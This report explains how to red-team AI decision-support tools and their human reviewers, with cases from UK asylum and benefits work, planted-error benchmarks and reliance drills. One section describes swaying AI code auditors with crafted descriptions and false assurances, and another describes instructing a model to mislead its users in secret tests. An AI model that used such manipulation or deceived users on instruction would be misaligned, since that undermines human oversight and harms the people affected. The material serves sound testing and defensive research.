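# Red-teaming AI decision-support tools and the people who review their recommendations

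## What is tested when a person reviews an AI recommendation

In many organisations, an AI tool recommends a decision and a person, the reviewer, accepts or overrides it. A bank may use such a tool to score loan applications, and a benefits agency may use one to pick out claims for investigation. The tool may score, flag, summarise or recommend, but the reviewer takes or approves the final decision. Red teaming is a search for a system's failures by people who try to cause them. When testers red-team a tool together with its reviewers, they look for cases the tool gets wrong and then check whether the reviewers catch the mistakes.

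### From an asylum interview to a decision

Caseworkers at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, decide asylum claims using interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. Since April 2026 they have had a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation, which uses a large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to write a short summary of each transcript. The tool does not recommend an outcome. The responsible minister told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

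Suppose a claimant says on page 31 of the transcript that the police detained her twice and that she fled because of the second detention. Her claim can be mishandled at several points.

If the transcript of an asylum interview records the applicant's answer wrongly, an accurate summary of the transcript will repeat the mistake. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the applicant may correct the transcript but never sees the summary.

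Next, the tool may misstate the second detention or leave it out. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), technical specialists read every summary in a 2024 pilot before the caseworkers received it, and they withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Layout also affects how easily a caseworker can check a summary. The designers left references to the transcript out of the pilot summaries to keep the tool simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

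The caseworker may then skim the transcript, or read all of it with the summary's version already in mind. Caseworkers with the tool got through a transcript 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Illingworth takes the saved minutes to be reading time, so that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. That may be too strong, because users described the summary as a refresher, and a reader who knows the outline of an account can get through it faster without skipping anything. The timings, which caseworkers logged themselves, fit either explanation.

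Finally, the caseworker decides the claim. They may refuse it because a single detention looks too slight, or may distrust a summary that was correct. A later check might still save the claim. But in the check Norris described, an assessor judges whether the caseworker considered all the documents, and could answer yes even if the summary's mistake had carried over into the decision.

The pilot yielded useful evidence about the tool but very little about how well caseworkers could catch its mistakes. When the Home Office interviewed people about over-reliance, nobody felt that the summary had influenced a decision. These answers are weak evidence, because a person who had absorbed a mistake from a summary would not know it. Quality checks on a sample of decisions are better evidence, and they gave similar results in both groups. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew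 to be faulty, so the caseworkers seldom faced the errors that make over-reliance harmful.

Between April and July 2026, specialists checked 203 summaries in live use, roughly 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, and 22% failed the first assessment, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of the 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed there, or 15% of the whole sample. It is unclear how the specialists defined a failure, so these rates can be compared only loosely with the pilot's 9%. Illingworth quotes a Home Office disclosure that specialists score whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a low score on that point cannot fail it, so a summary that omitted the second detention could pass.

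The Open Rights Group, which gathered these figures in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, wants the Home Office to suspend the tool and commission an independent audit. The Home Office replied, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the department regularly monitors the tools. Neither side's figures measure how often those caseworkers notice a faulty summary.

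### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In a discussion of hiring tools, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they take the output as a shortcut and stop looking for other information.

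A reviewer makes a commission error by acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the summary gives the wrong year for an arrest and the caseworker refuses the claim as inconsistent. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when the summary leaves out the second detention and the caseworker never learns of it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight tasks and written scenarios, defines a commission error as following a directive without verifying it against other available information, or in spite of that information. A test for commission errors must therefore give the person access to contrary evidence. A test for omission errors needs a comparison group without the tool, since people also overlook things when they work unaided. Skitka gave one group of students an automated aid that failed to signal six of 100 events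 and gave another group no aid. The students with the aid missed more of those six events than the students without it.

Automation bias also occurs with software that isn't AI. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, cite the British Post Office, where faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People trusted the software despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, which meant believing that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

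Automation bias is a tendency in people, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance happen on a particular case. Over-reliance is following the tool on a case the reviewer would have decided better alone. Under-reliance is rejecting the tool's output on a case where following it would have given a better decision. The simplest way to look for either is to sort cases by whether the advice was right and whether the reviewer accepted it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of advice drawn from several kinds of data, has names for the four outcomes:

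| | Reviewer accepts the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| Advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

A test has to count all four. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no recommendations and is right on 75% of cases, the rate in that study. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation will also be right on 75% of cases, and will look fairly competent if the test measures only overall accuracy, despite catching no errors. A reviewer who rejects every recommendation will get that 75% wrong, but will look perfect if the test counts only caught errors.

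The four outcomes also don't show why a reviewer agreed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. This is easy to count, but a caseworker who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without the tool. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter scheme that starts from the reviewer's own first decision. A reviewer who was right but switches to follow wrong advice has over-relied, while one who was wrong should switch if the advice is right. If the first decision already matches the advice, the case shows nothing about reliance, because the reviewer may have held the same opinion anyway. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), which proposes exercises that secretly worsen a tool's output to see whether its user notices, also compares the advice with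 the answer the person would have reached alone.

Few offices ask staff to record a decision before they see the tool's output, and committing to an answer first may change how a person treats the advice. A test can instead use an unaided baseline, which measures how well comparable reviewers decide the same cases without the tool.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) questions whether reliance should be judged by results at all, since nobody knows at the moment of decision whether the advice will prove correct. It proposes asking instead whether the reviewer defers to the tool when the tool can be expected to do better. If a tool is right on 95 of 100 cases of some type, and a reviewer alone would be right on 80, following the tool is a sensible policy, even on the five cases where it fails. By this standard, a reviewer who misses a planted error, a mistake that testers deliberately put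 into a case file or the tool's output, may have acted reasonably. This objection has force where the reviewer has no means of checking, but much less in an asylum office, where the transcript is in the file, the rules require the caseworker to read it, and part of the job is to find the five cases the tool gets wrong.

### How far automation bias extends to AI tools

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis guided by over 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. Older studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found omission and commission errors with automation that involved no AI. Later studies found the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and evidence from tasks with generative AI has accumulated since the report's first edition in January 2025. The size and duration of the bias appear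 to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability, so a rate measured in one office is a poor guide to the rate in another.

In one experiment, 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A caseworker also has to make extra effort to check a summary that lacks page references. But caseworkers have more training and far more at stake than people doing an annotation task, so the finding is a reason to test caseworkers but can't be used to estimate how well they would do.

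Bengio and colleagues also cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% some months after AI support arrived. If reviewers elsewhere lose skill in the same way, they become less able to catch the tool's errors, and a baseline of their unaided performance from before the tool's introduction goes out of date. This is one study, and the authors call for more work on the question.

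The remedies they list include making people more accountable for decisions, helping users form accurate expectations of a tool, and testing staff periodically. They warn that how useful these measures are depends heavily on context. Researchers also have little access to data on how people use these systems in practice, and few studies follow users for long.

### Red teaming, from war games to AI

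*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red-teaming" to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), the US military coined the term for exercises in which some of its own forces played the Soviet enemy. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began to use red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems, and the practice spread through cybersecurity. After the attacks of September 2001, the Defense Department set up formal red teams to challenge its own assumptions. AI developers widely adopted the method after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers at the DEF CON hacking conference tried to make large language models produce harmful content.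 That year a US executive order, since rescinded, called on developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking about a whole plan or organisation, and that in AI it has narrowed to looking for flaws in the model. They want red teams to start before anyone builds the system and to ask, among other things, how its users might come to over-rely on it.

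### Why a test of the tool alone is not enough

The number of wrong decisions depends on how reviewers respond to a tool's recommendations as well as on the tool's error rate. For example, two tools might each handle 1,000 cases. The first makes 100 mistakes, most of them glaring, and reviewers catch 90. The second makes only 40, but they are plausible, and reviewers catch 10. The first tool leaves 10 wrong decisions and the second leaves 30. A test of the tools alone would favour the second and miss the problem, because it cannot measure how many mistakes reviewers notice. Reviewers also reject some correct advice, which adds wrong decisions that the tool did not make.

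The same tool can also produce different results when different people or organisations use it. Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation. They contrast how the US Army managed its Patriot missile system, where it leaned towards trusting the machine, with how the US Navy managed its AEGIS combat system, where it leaned towards trusting the human operator. Harm occurred under both approaches, in the Navy's case through a bias against the automation. They conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error.

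Security research on AI has mostly left out the reviewer. Much of it concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to make a model err. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on the subject from 2021 to 2025. They filtered the papers by keyword, compared the abstracts with descriptions of six human-related topics and checked the results by hand. Nine papers, about 0.1%, dealt meaningfully with human factors. The automated filter may have missed a few, and the list does not cover psychology or human-computer interaction, where researchers have studied wrong advice for decades. The count therefore shows only how seldom people who attack models study reviewers.

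There are five kinds of evidence. Tests of the tool alone, such as the specialists' reading of asylum summaries, can establish how often the tool goes wrong and on what inputs. Controlled experiments can establish whether wrong advice causes people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, because researchers decide who receives it. However, the participants know they are in a study and often do a different job in ordinary life. Planted tests in live work show only whether working reviewers catch known errors among their usual cases. Records of deployed tools show how often officials depart from real recommendations, but the right answer in those cases may remain unknown, so a low override rate can mean a good tool or inattentive officials. Reports of red-team exercises show which failures a particular group of testers produced and how the organisation searched for them. One such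 failure proves that it can happen, but the other methods are needed to estimate how often it does.

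## Tests of the tool without a reviewer

An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers catch a tool's mistakes must first find out what mistakes the tool makes. Testers can do this without reviewers by preparing case files whose right answers they know, running the tool on them and checking its output against those answers. A red team picks or alters cases so that the tool is likely to fail, whereas an ordinary accuracy test uses a sample of typical cases.

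### Planted errors, missing documents and contradictions

To plant an error, a tester takes a file that seems sound, changes one thing in it and runs the tool on both versions. In an asylum file, the tester might change the date of an arrest on one page of the transcript so that it contradicts another page. A good summary would give both dates, because a caseworker who saw only one would have no hint of the conflict. The tester might also remove a medical report that the claimant mentions in the interview, to see whether the tool flags it as missing. If a tool produces only a score, the tester checks whether the score changes and whether the tool can decline to score an incomplete file. Running the tool on the unaltered version shows whether it raises false alarms, since a tool that flagged every file would catch every planted error.

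Two benchmarks from November 2026 applied this method to AI systems that look for mistakes in scientific papers. Like a benefits claim, a paper is a long document whose statements have to agree with each other, and a person decides what to do about the system's comments.

### A hundred errors in psychology papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 10 errors in each of 10 open-access psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 kinds, ranging from statistical slips to unsupported causal claims. The AI systems found nearly all the errors in the first set, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting text. One deletion removed the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Litvak then ran the altered papers through models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and through two commercial reviewing services. Another language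 model judged whether each system's comments matched the planted errors.

The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a service called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from combining different systems. The tests ran from March to June 2026, and developers have since upgraded their models, so the ranking is less useful than the general pattern.

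All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration (a public record of a study's plan, made before the data come in). A careful reader would ask about these omissions, because without that information the researchers could have reported only the results that suited them. But nothing in the remaining text was wrong, and the systems were given only the altered paper. Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test by Fu and colleagues, in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even with the original document to compare.

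A tool that misses deletions can lead to omission errors. A caseworker given a list of ten problems with a file will probably look into those ten and may assume the rest is in order, much as Skitka's students relied on their automated aid to signal every event. Litvak's benchmark involved no human reviewers, so this link is an inference, but it is a good reason to include deletions among the cases that testers later show to people. Ordinary software can check that a claim comes with the required payslips, but not whether a sentence is missing from a witness statement.

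Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in its best run, about 51 per paper. The original papers had flaws of their own, so some comments on unplanted problems may have been right, but nobody established how many. Systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments, so a high score may partly reflect a tendency to comment more. False alarms matter most for the pooled result, because an editor who wanted all 93 catches would have to sort through the comments from all eleven runs. Those runs produced 3,641 comments, including duplicates, or roughly 364 per paper.

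Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors and the scoring, and says a few of the errors may be faulty. That could shift the totals slightly, but it is unlikely to explain why the seven errors that were always missed were all of one kind.

### Errors of graded severity

A larger benchmark did measure false alarms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors of four types in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Citation errors misreport another paper's content, numerical errors make numbers inconsistent, mathematical errors make an equation wrong, and general errors range from typos to contradictions between abstract and body.

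Each type of error came in three grades. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal of a figure in the abstract. A clear one gave a sample of 29,000 galaxies in the body of a paper whose abstract gave 290,000. A blatant one divided a whole into parts of 40% and 75%. Every paper had one clean copy and three altered copies. Each altered copy had at most four errors, to keep it fairly realistic.

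Twelve AI systems reviewed the papers, although one reviewed only the astrophysics set. A majority vote of three language models from different companies determined whether a review had found each error. One researcher independently checked 132 of the same cases, all for a single paper, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel counted the error as found and the researcher did not, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

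The table gives average detection rates, leaving out two small systems that found almost nothing.

| Error type | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numerical | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Mathematical | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
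| General | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

The systems found blatant errors most easily in every row, but they found clear general errors less often than subtle general errors. The subtle ones included typos and repeated words. The clear ones included a mention of preliminary checks that appeared nowhere else in the paper, and a method that did not match the results. A tool can therefore be good at finding typos and still miss an unsupported claim. Testers who grade planted errors by how serious they look to a person should not assume that the tool will find the serious ones more easily.

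Citation errors were the hardest to find, because the system often had to open another document. In astrophysics the best detection rate was 47%, from Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves and that always retrieves the cited papers it checks. No other system scored above 27%. Claude Code, a coding agent, could also have fetched the cited papers, but according to its logs it never did. In machine learning Skepthical's advantage disappeared, apparently because the models had already learned much of the literature. A case file is more like the astrophysics papers, since no model has learned a claimant's bank statements in advance. If a tool's recommendation depends on attachments, testers should check that the tool opens them.

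Detection also depended heavily on the instructions. With the same model and software, Claude Code found 29% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee's report and 61% when given detailed instructions. A test result therefore applies only to the configuration tested, and an organisation has to repeat the test when its supplier changes the model or the prompt.

To measure false alarms, the researchers examined what each system flagged in the clean copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Mathematical flags were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A reviewer who repeatedly sees false flags may begin to dismiss correct ones as well, which is under-reliance. Improving detection could also increase false alarms. When GPT-5.5 received a short list of error types to look for, its detection rate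 in astrophysics rose from 61% to 69%, but the false share of its flags roughly doubled, from 9% to 17%. The false-alarm figures are less reliable than the detection rates because the judging models often gave different verdicts on whether a flag was false, and no person checked those verdicts.

### Paired cases and comparisons between groups

A tool may also fail some groups of people more than others. Testers can check for this by writing two files that are identical except for a protected characteristic, a trait such as age, race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. They run each file repeatedly to measure how much the output varies by chance. If the results for the two files differ by more than that, the characteristic made the difference. Testers make up the files, so they don't need data on real applicants.

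Paired cases have a weakness because a characteristic such as age is reflected in many parts of a real file. An older claimant usually has a longer work history, so a tool that never reads the date of birth may still respond to the work history. Changing only the date of birth would not reveal this. Testers could make the pair more realistic by also changing everything that goes with age, but then they could not tell which change had affected the result.

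The alternative is to compare how the tool treats real groups. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) did this for a model that scores requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. The model refers high-risk requests to an official, who approves or declines them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, compares the share of each group's requests that the model referred and the share of those referrals that officials declined. DWP counts a referral as correct if the official declined the request. It divided each group's rate by that of the largest group, so a ratio of 1 means no difference, and called a disparity notable if the ratio was below 0.80 or above 1.25.

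| Group | Compared with | Ratio of referral rates | Ratio of correct-referral rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
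| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49.24 should be treated with caution because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data. The result for those aged 55 to 65 is more informative. The model referred their requests 2.8 times as often as those of the comparison group, and the referrals were correct little more than half as often. The share of their requests that the model referred and an official then approved was therefore more than 2.8 times as high. That share was also more than twice as high for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. DWP accepted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups and decided to retrain it, but judged the concern of discrimination to be minimal and kept the model in use.

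DWP counted a result as good if both ratios pointed the same way, which can hide a problem. Couples passed because both of their ratios were below 1. But the model referred them almost as often as single claimants, and those referrals were correct only a quarter as often. If officials declined more than about a fifth of the requests referred from single claimants, the model sent a larger share of couples' legitimate requests for checking than of single claimants'. The assessment gives the ratios without the underlying rates, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

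The second measure also depends on the officials' judgement, because it treats their decisions as the right answers. If officials were more inclined to suspect the groups that the model over-referred, the model would look more accurate than it was. DWP reduces this risk by not telling officials which requests the model picked, but that cannot remove any prejudices they already hold.

DWP tested only one of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act 2010, which was age. It did not test the other eight: sex, race, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Claimants can answer a voluntary equality questionnaire, but fewer than 70% of those the model rated high-risk had done so, which was below DWP's threshold. DWP warned that its figures on couples and illness could not stand in for data on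 marriage or disability. It also treated nationality as unprotected, although section 9 of the Act includes nationality in its definition of race. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That is a little too strong, since DWP could survey a sample of the people it refers or run paired cases. But the assessment provides no evidence that the model treats women and men, or people of different ethnic groups, alike.

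The nationality result shows why an organisation may need both kinds of test. DWP satisfied IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). If so, two requests that differed only in nationality would receive the same score, and the model would pass a paired test. Yet it referred non-UK nationals at more than twice the rate of UK nationals, presumably because other details of their requests resembled past frauds.

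DWP's main answer to concerns about unfairness is that a person always makes the decision. It gave the same answer in an earlier analysis, in February 2024, that found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. That analysis did not mention automation bias, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The issue now extends beyond advances. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is testing an AI model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review.

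### Text written to sway the tool

If a tool reads applications, an applicant, or an adviser working for many applicants, could try to sway the outcome by including text meant for the tool and not for the official. The text might give the tool instructions or claim that someone has already verified a document. To test for this, a red team adds such text to a file whose right answer it knows and compares the tool's output with its output for the original file. The team should also check whether the reviewer's screen displays the added text, since reviewers can hardly allow for text they never see.

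The available evidence comes from AI systems that check code for security flaws. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises several experiments with conflicting results. Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real flaws from working review systems by repeatedly refining the descriptions that accompany code changes. Cruder attempts could backfire by arousing suspicion. Thornton, however, found that misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on leading models across 100 samples. A red team that makes one crude attempt and sees no effect has therefore learned little about what a persistent attacker could do. In a third experiment, withholding unverifiable comments from the model worked better than telling it to distrust them. A benefits agency can't fully copy that defence, because an applicant's own account is often the main evidence.

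### Whether a second AI can check the first

Litvak's pooled result seems to favour adding a second AI, since different systems, working separately, caught different errors. In practice, though, a second AI often reads the first tool's output along with the file, and may then defer to that output much as a person might.

Liu and Gao tested this in October 2026 with language models that audit code. They used pairs of functions (short units of a program), one with a security flaw and one in which programmers had repaired it. An analysis tool supplied notes on each function, and the researchers falsified some of the notes. The falsified notes were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The model could refute either kind by reading the code. The study covered 916 pairs, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits.

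In the main comparison, the model deepseek-chat detected 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. With false alarms, the share of repaired functions it correctly judged safe rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarms led it to look for the check, which it then found.

Accuracy alone can mislead here, because a model that calls nearly all code unsafe has little room to move when it receives a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

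- assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for flawed functions
- alarm shift = P(unsafe | false alarm) − P(unsafe | true notes), for repaired functions
- asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

If a model followed both kinds of note equally, the asymmetry would be zero. The asymmetry averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) across seven models that the researchers had not used to develop the measure. False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 11 percentage points on average, while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "unsafe". One of the seven, which flagged almost everything, did not show this pattern.

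The main cause seems to be that the models don't check the assurances. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false claims in the alarms and 76% of those in the assurances. Difficulty may still play some part, because confirming that something is absent means searching the whole function. The model was less likely to refute all the false claims about a function when they were assurances.

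Warnings in the prompt proved unreliable. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% in the first set of functions, but in a new set the gain was small and could have been due to chance. A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each note with the code, then audited the code using a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On new cases, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

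For a public body, the equivalent of an assurance would be a note from the tool saying that the documents are complete or the account is consistent. Liu and Gao's experiment concerned code, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for casework. It does suggest that a second AI should examine the file without seeing the first tool's conclusions, or check each conclusion against the documents in a separate step. Neither arrangement would have caught the seven deletions in Litvak's benchmark, which every system missed while working independently.

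### What tests of the tool cannot show

A tool's detection rate for planted errors depends on the mixture of errors testers choose, so it is not an estimate of how the tool performs on real files. Suppose a tool catches 90% of contradictions and 20% of missing documents. If testers plant equal numbers of each, it will catch 55% of the errors. If nine in ten faults in real files are missing documents and the rest are contradictions, it will catch 27%. Litvak spread the errors evenly across categories and acknowledges that nobody knows how common each kind is in published papers. An organisation can learn more about its own mixture from appeals and corrected decisions, although these also omit faults that nobody noticed.

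Red teams also find only the failures they think to look for. As a partial remedy, DWP sends officials a random sample of the requests that the model rated low-risk. This can uncover fraud that the model missed for reasons nobody predicted, if the officials recognise it.

An organisation can't learn from these tests which of the tool's failures its reviewers would catch. That depends on what a caseworker reads, how much time they have and how far they trust the summary, none of which testers can observe by running the tool on its own.

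## How to design a test with planted errors

Once testers know how a tool fails, they can test whether its reviewers catch those failures. They take a case whose right answer they know, show the reviewer a wrong recommendation and record whether the reviewer accepts it. The same reviewers can look careful or careless depending on how obvious the errors are, how often they appear and how much time the reviewers have to check.

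### The reliance drill

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Rosco Hunter and three colleagues describe a version of this test for real workplaces. An investigator secretly adds mistakes to the output of a tool people use at work. Users who reject the mistakes pass, and those who accept them are flagged as possibly over-reliant. The test is modeled on phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails to see who falls for them.

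The investigator first chooses an error, which must make the advice worse than the answer the user would have reached alone without being too obvious. If any mistake is unacceptable, a small error is enough. If speed also matters, a quick, roughly right answer may be better than a slow, perfect one, so managers have to decide how bad the advice must be before following it counts as a failure. If they can't decide, Hunter and colleagues suggest using errors of varying severity. Missing an obvious error is stronger evidence of over-reliance than missing a minor one.

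The next step is to assess the risk. An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result, but a user who follows the planted advice may harm someone. Investigators should run a live drill only if they are confident they can stop it in time, which is harder when decisions are urgent or irreversible. In one of the paper's examples, doctors use AI to draft replies to patients' emails. The software could block outgoing messages during a drill, and doctors could suspend drills when a message was urgent. For nuclear command and control, the paper rules out live drills and allows only exercises in a training environment.

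The investigator then runs the drill, which in the email example means planting a mistake in about one draft in a thousand. Afterwards, the investigator checks whether any planted mistake did real harm and looks for side effects, such as staff becoming anxious, rejecting good advice or switching to AI tools that their employer can't monitor. A debriefing can explain the drill's purpose and discourage overreaction.

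The last step is to correct any over-reliance, first with a warning, then with a training course for people who keep missing errors. If many people fail, the organisation may need to redesign the procedure or withdraw the tool. In a benefits office, someone would have to hold back every decision on a planted case until the testers had removed the error. The law may also limit how far a public body can deceive its staff.

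Hunter and colleagues have proposed the drill but not tried it. They sketch a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone and a second would have AI advice. A third would have the same advice, but the researchers would falsify it on one or two questions and then tell the students how they had done. If the third group over-relied less than the second and scored at least as well overall, the drill would have helped. Nobody appears to have published such a trial by December 2026. The drill is a sensible way to look for over-reliance, but there is no direct evidence that it reduces the problem.

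The paper suggests giving the model a hidden instruction to mislead the user, which worked on GPT-4o mini in 2024 but is already dated. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe a commercial test of how well people work with AI. When they told a current model to state a falsehood, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the test. They now let the model answer normally and then insert the error with ordinary code, so the tester also knows exactly what has changed.

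### Why the test needs an unaided baseline

The drill counts reliance on advice as over-reliance only when the person would have solved the problem better alone, so it needs a baseline group that works without the tool. This group has to decide the same cases, since tools often go wrong on cases that people also find hard. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. In cases where the AI was wrong and one person working alone was right, a second person working alone was right only 47% of the time. A baseline taken from easier cases would make unaided reviewers look too good, and the tester would blame the tool for mistakes that people would have made anyway.

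Alternatively, the tester can ask each reviewer for an answer before showing the advice. Of the 22 studies covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 did this. It allows two more precise measures:

- relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice
- relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep their answer against wrong advice

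In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people switched to correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. On those figures, under-reliance was the bigger problem.

Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may make people less willing to change it, but *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) defends this two-step method, arguing that people who see the advice with the question have less reason to engage with the task, which can artificially inflate measured over-reliance. This argument suits tests of students who try a problem before consulting a chatbot. In an office where staff see the tool's output first, low engagement is part of what the test should detect, so testers should show the output at the usual moment and use a separate unaided group as the baseline. They should also recruit the office's own staff. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used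 novices, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation.

### Choosing and placing the errors

The best source of errors to plant is the tool's own past errors. For tools that write summaries, Peh and colleagues plant unsupported statements and omissions of relevant content, both of which published studies have found to be common. Invented errors of a kind the tool would never make may be less useful. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that people's ratings of an AI depended on how plausible its misses were, as well as on how many there were. An absurd planted error might therefore change how a reviewer regards the tool for the rest of the session.

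*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and then making a single known change. With one change per case, the tester can tell what the reviewer missed. The protocol also compares results under neutral conditions with results after an explicit request for an audit, and testers can do the same with reviewers. If reviewers catch an error only when asked to look for errors, they can find it but don't normally check. If they still miss it, the file may be too hard to check, and telling them to be more vigilant won't help.

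Planted errors should vary in how easy they are to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants did six programming tasks with an AI agent, in two rounds of three. Each round had one task with no defect, one with a silent defect and one with a blatant defect, in random order. In an asylum summary, a blatant error might be the wrong country of origin, and a silent error might be the omission of a second detention. A caseworker who catches the wrong country but misses the omission is probably reading the summary without comparing it with the transcript.

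The same study separately measures how thoroughly people think they checked, what they did to check and whether they dealt with the defect. Testers can do the same by asking reviewers how confident they are and logging which documents they open. Asking such questions may not affect the results much. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), over-reliance was 34.8% among people who had to report their trust in the AI and 37.2% among those who did not.

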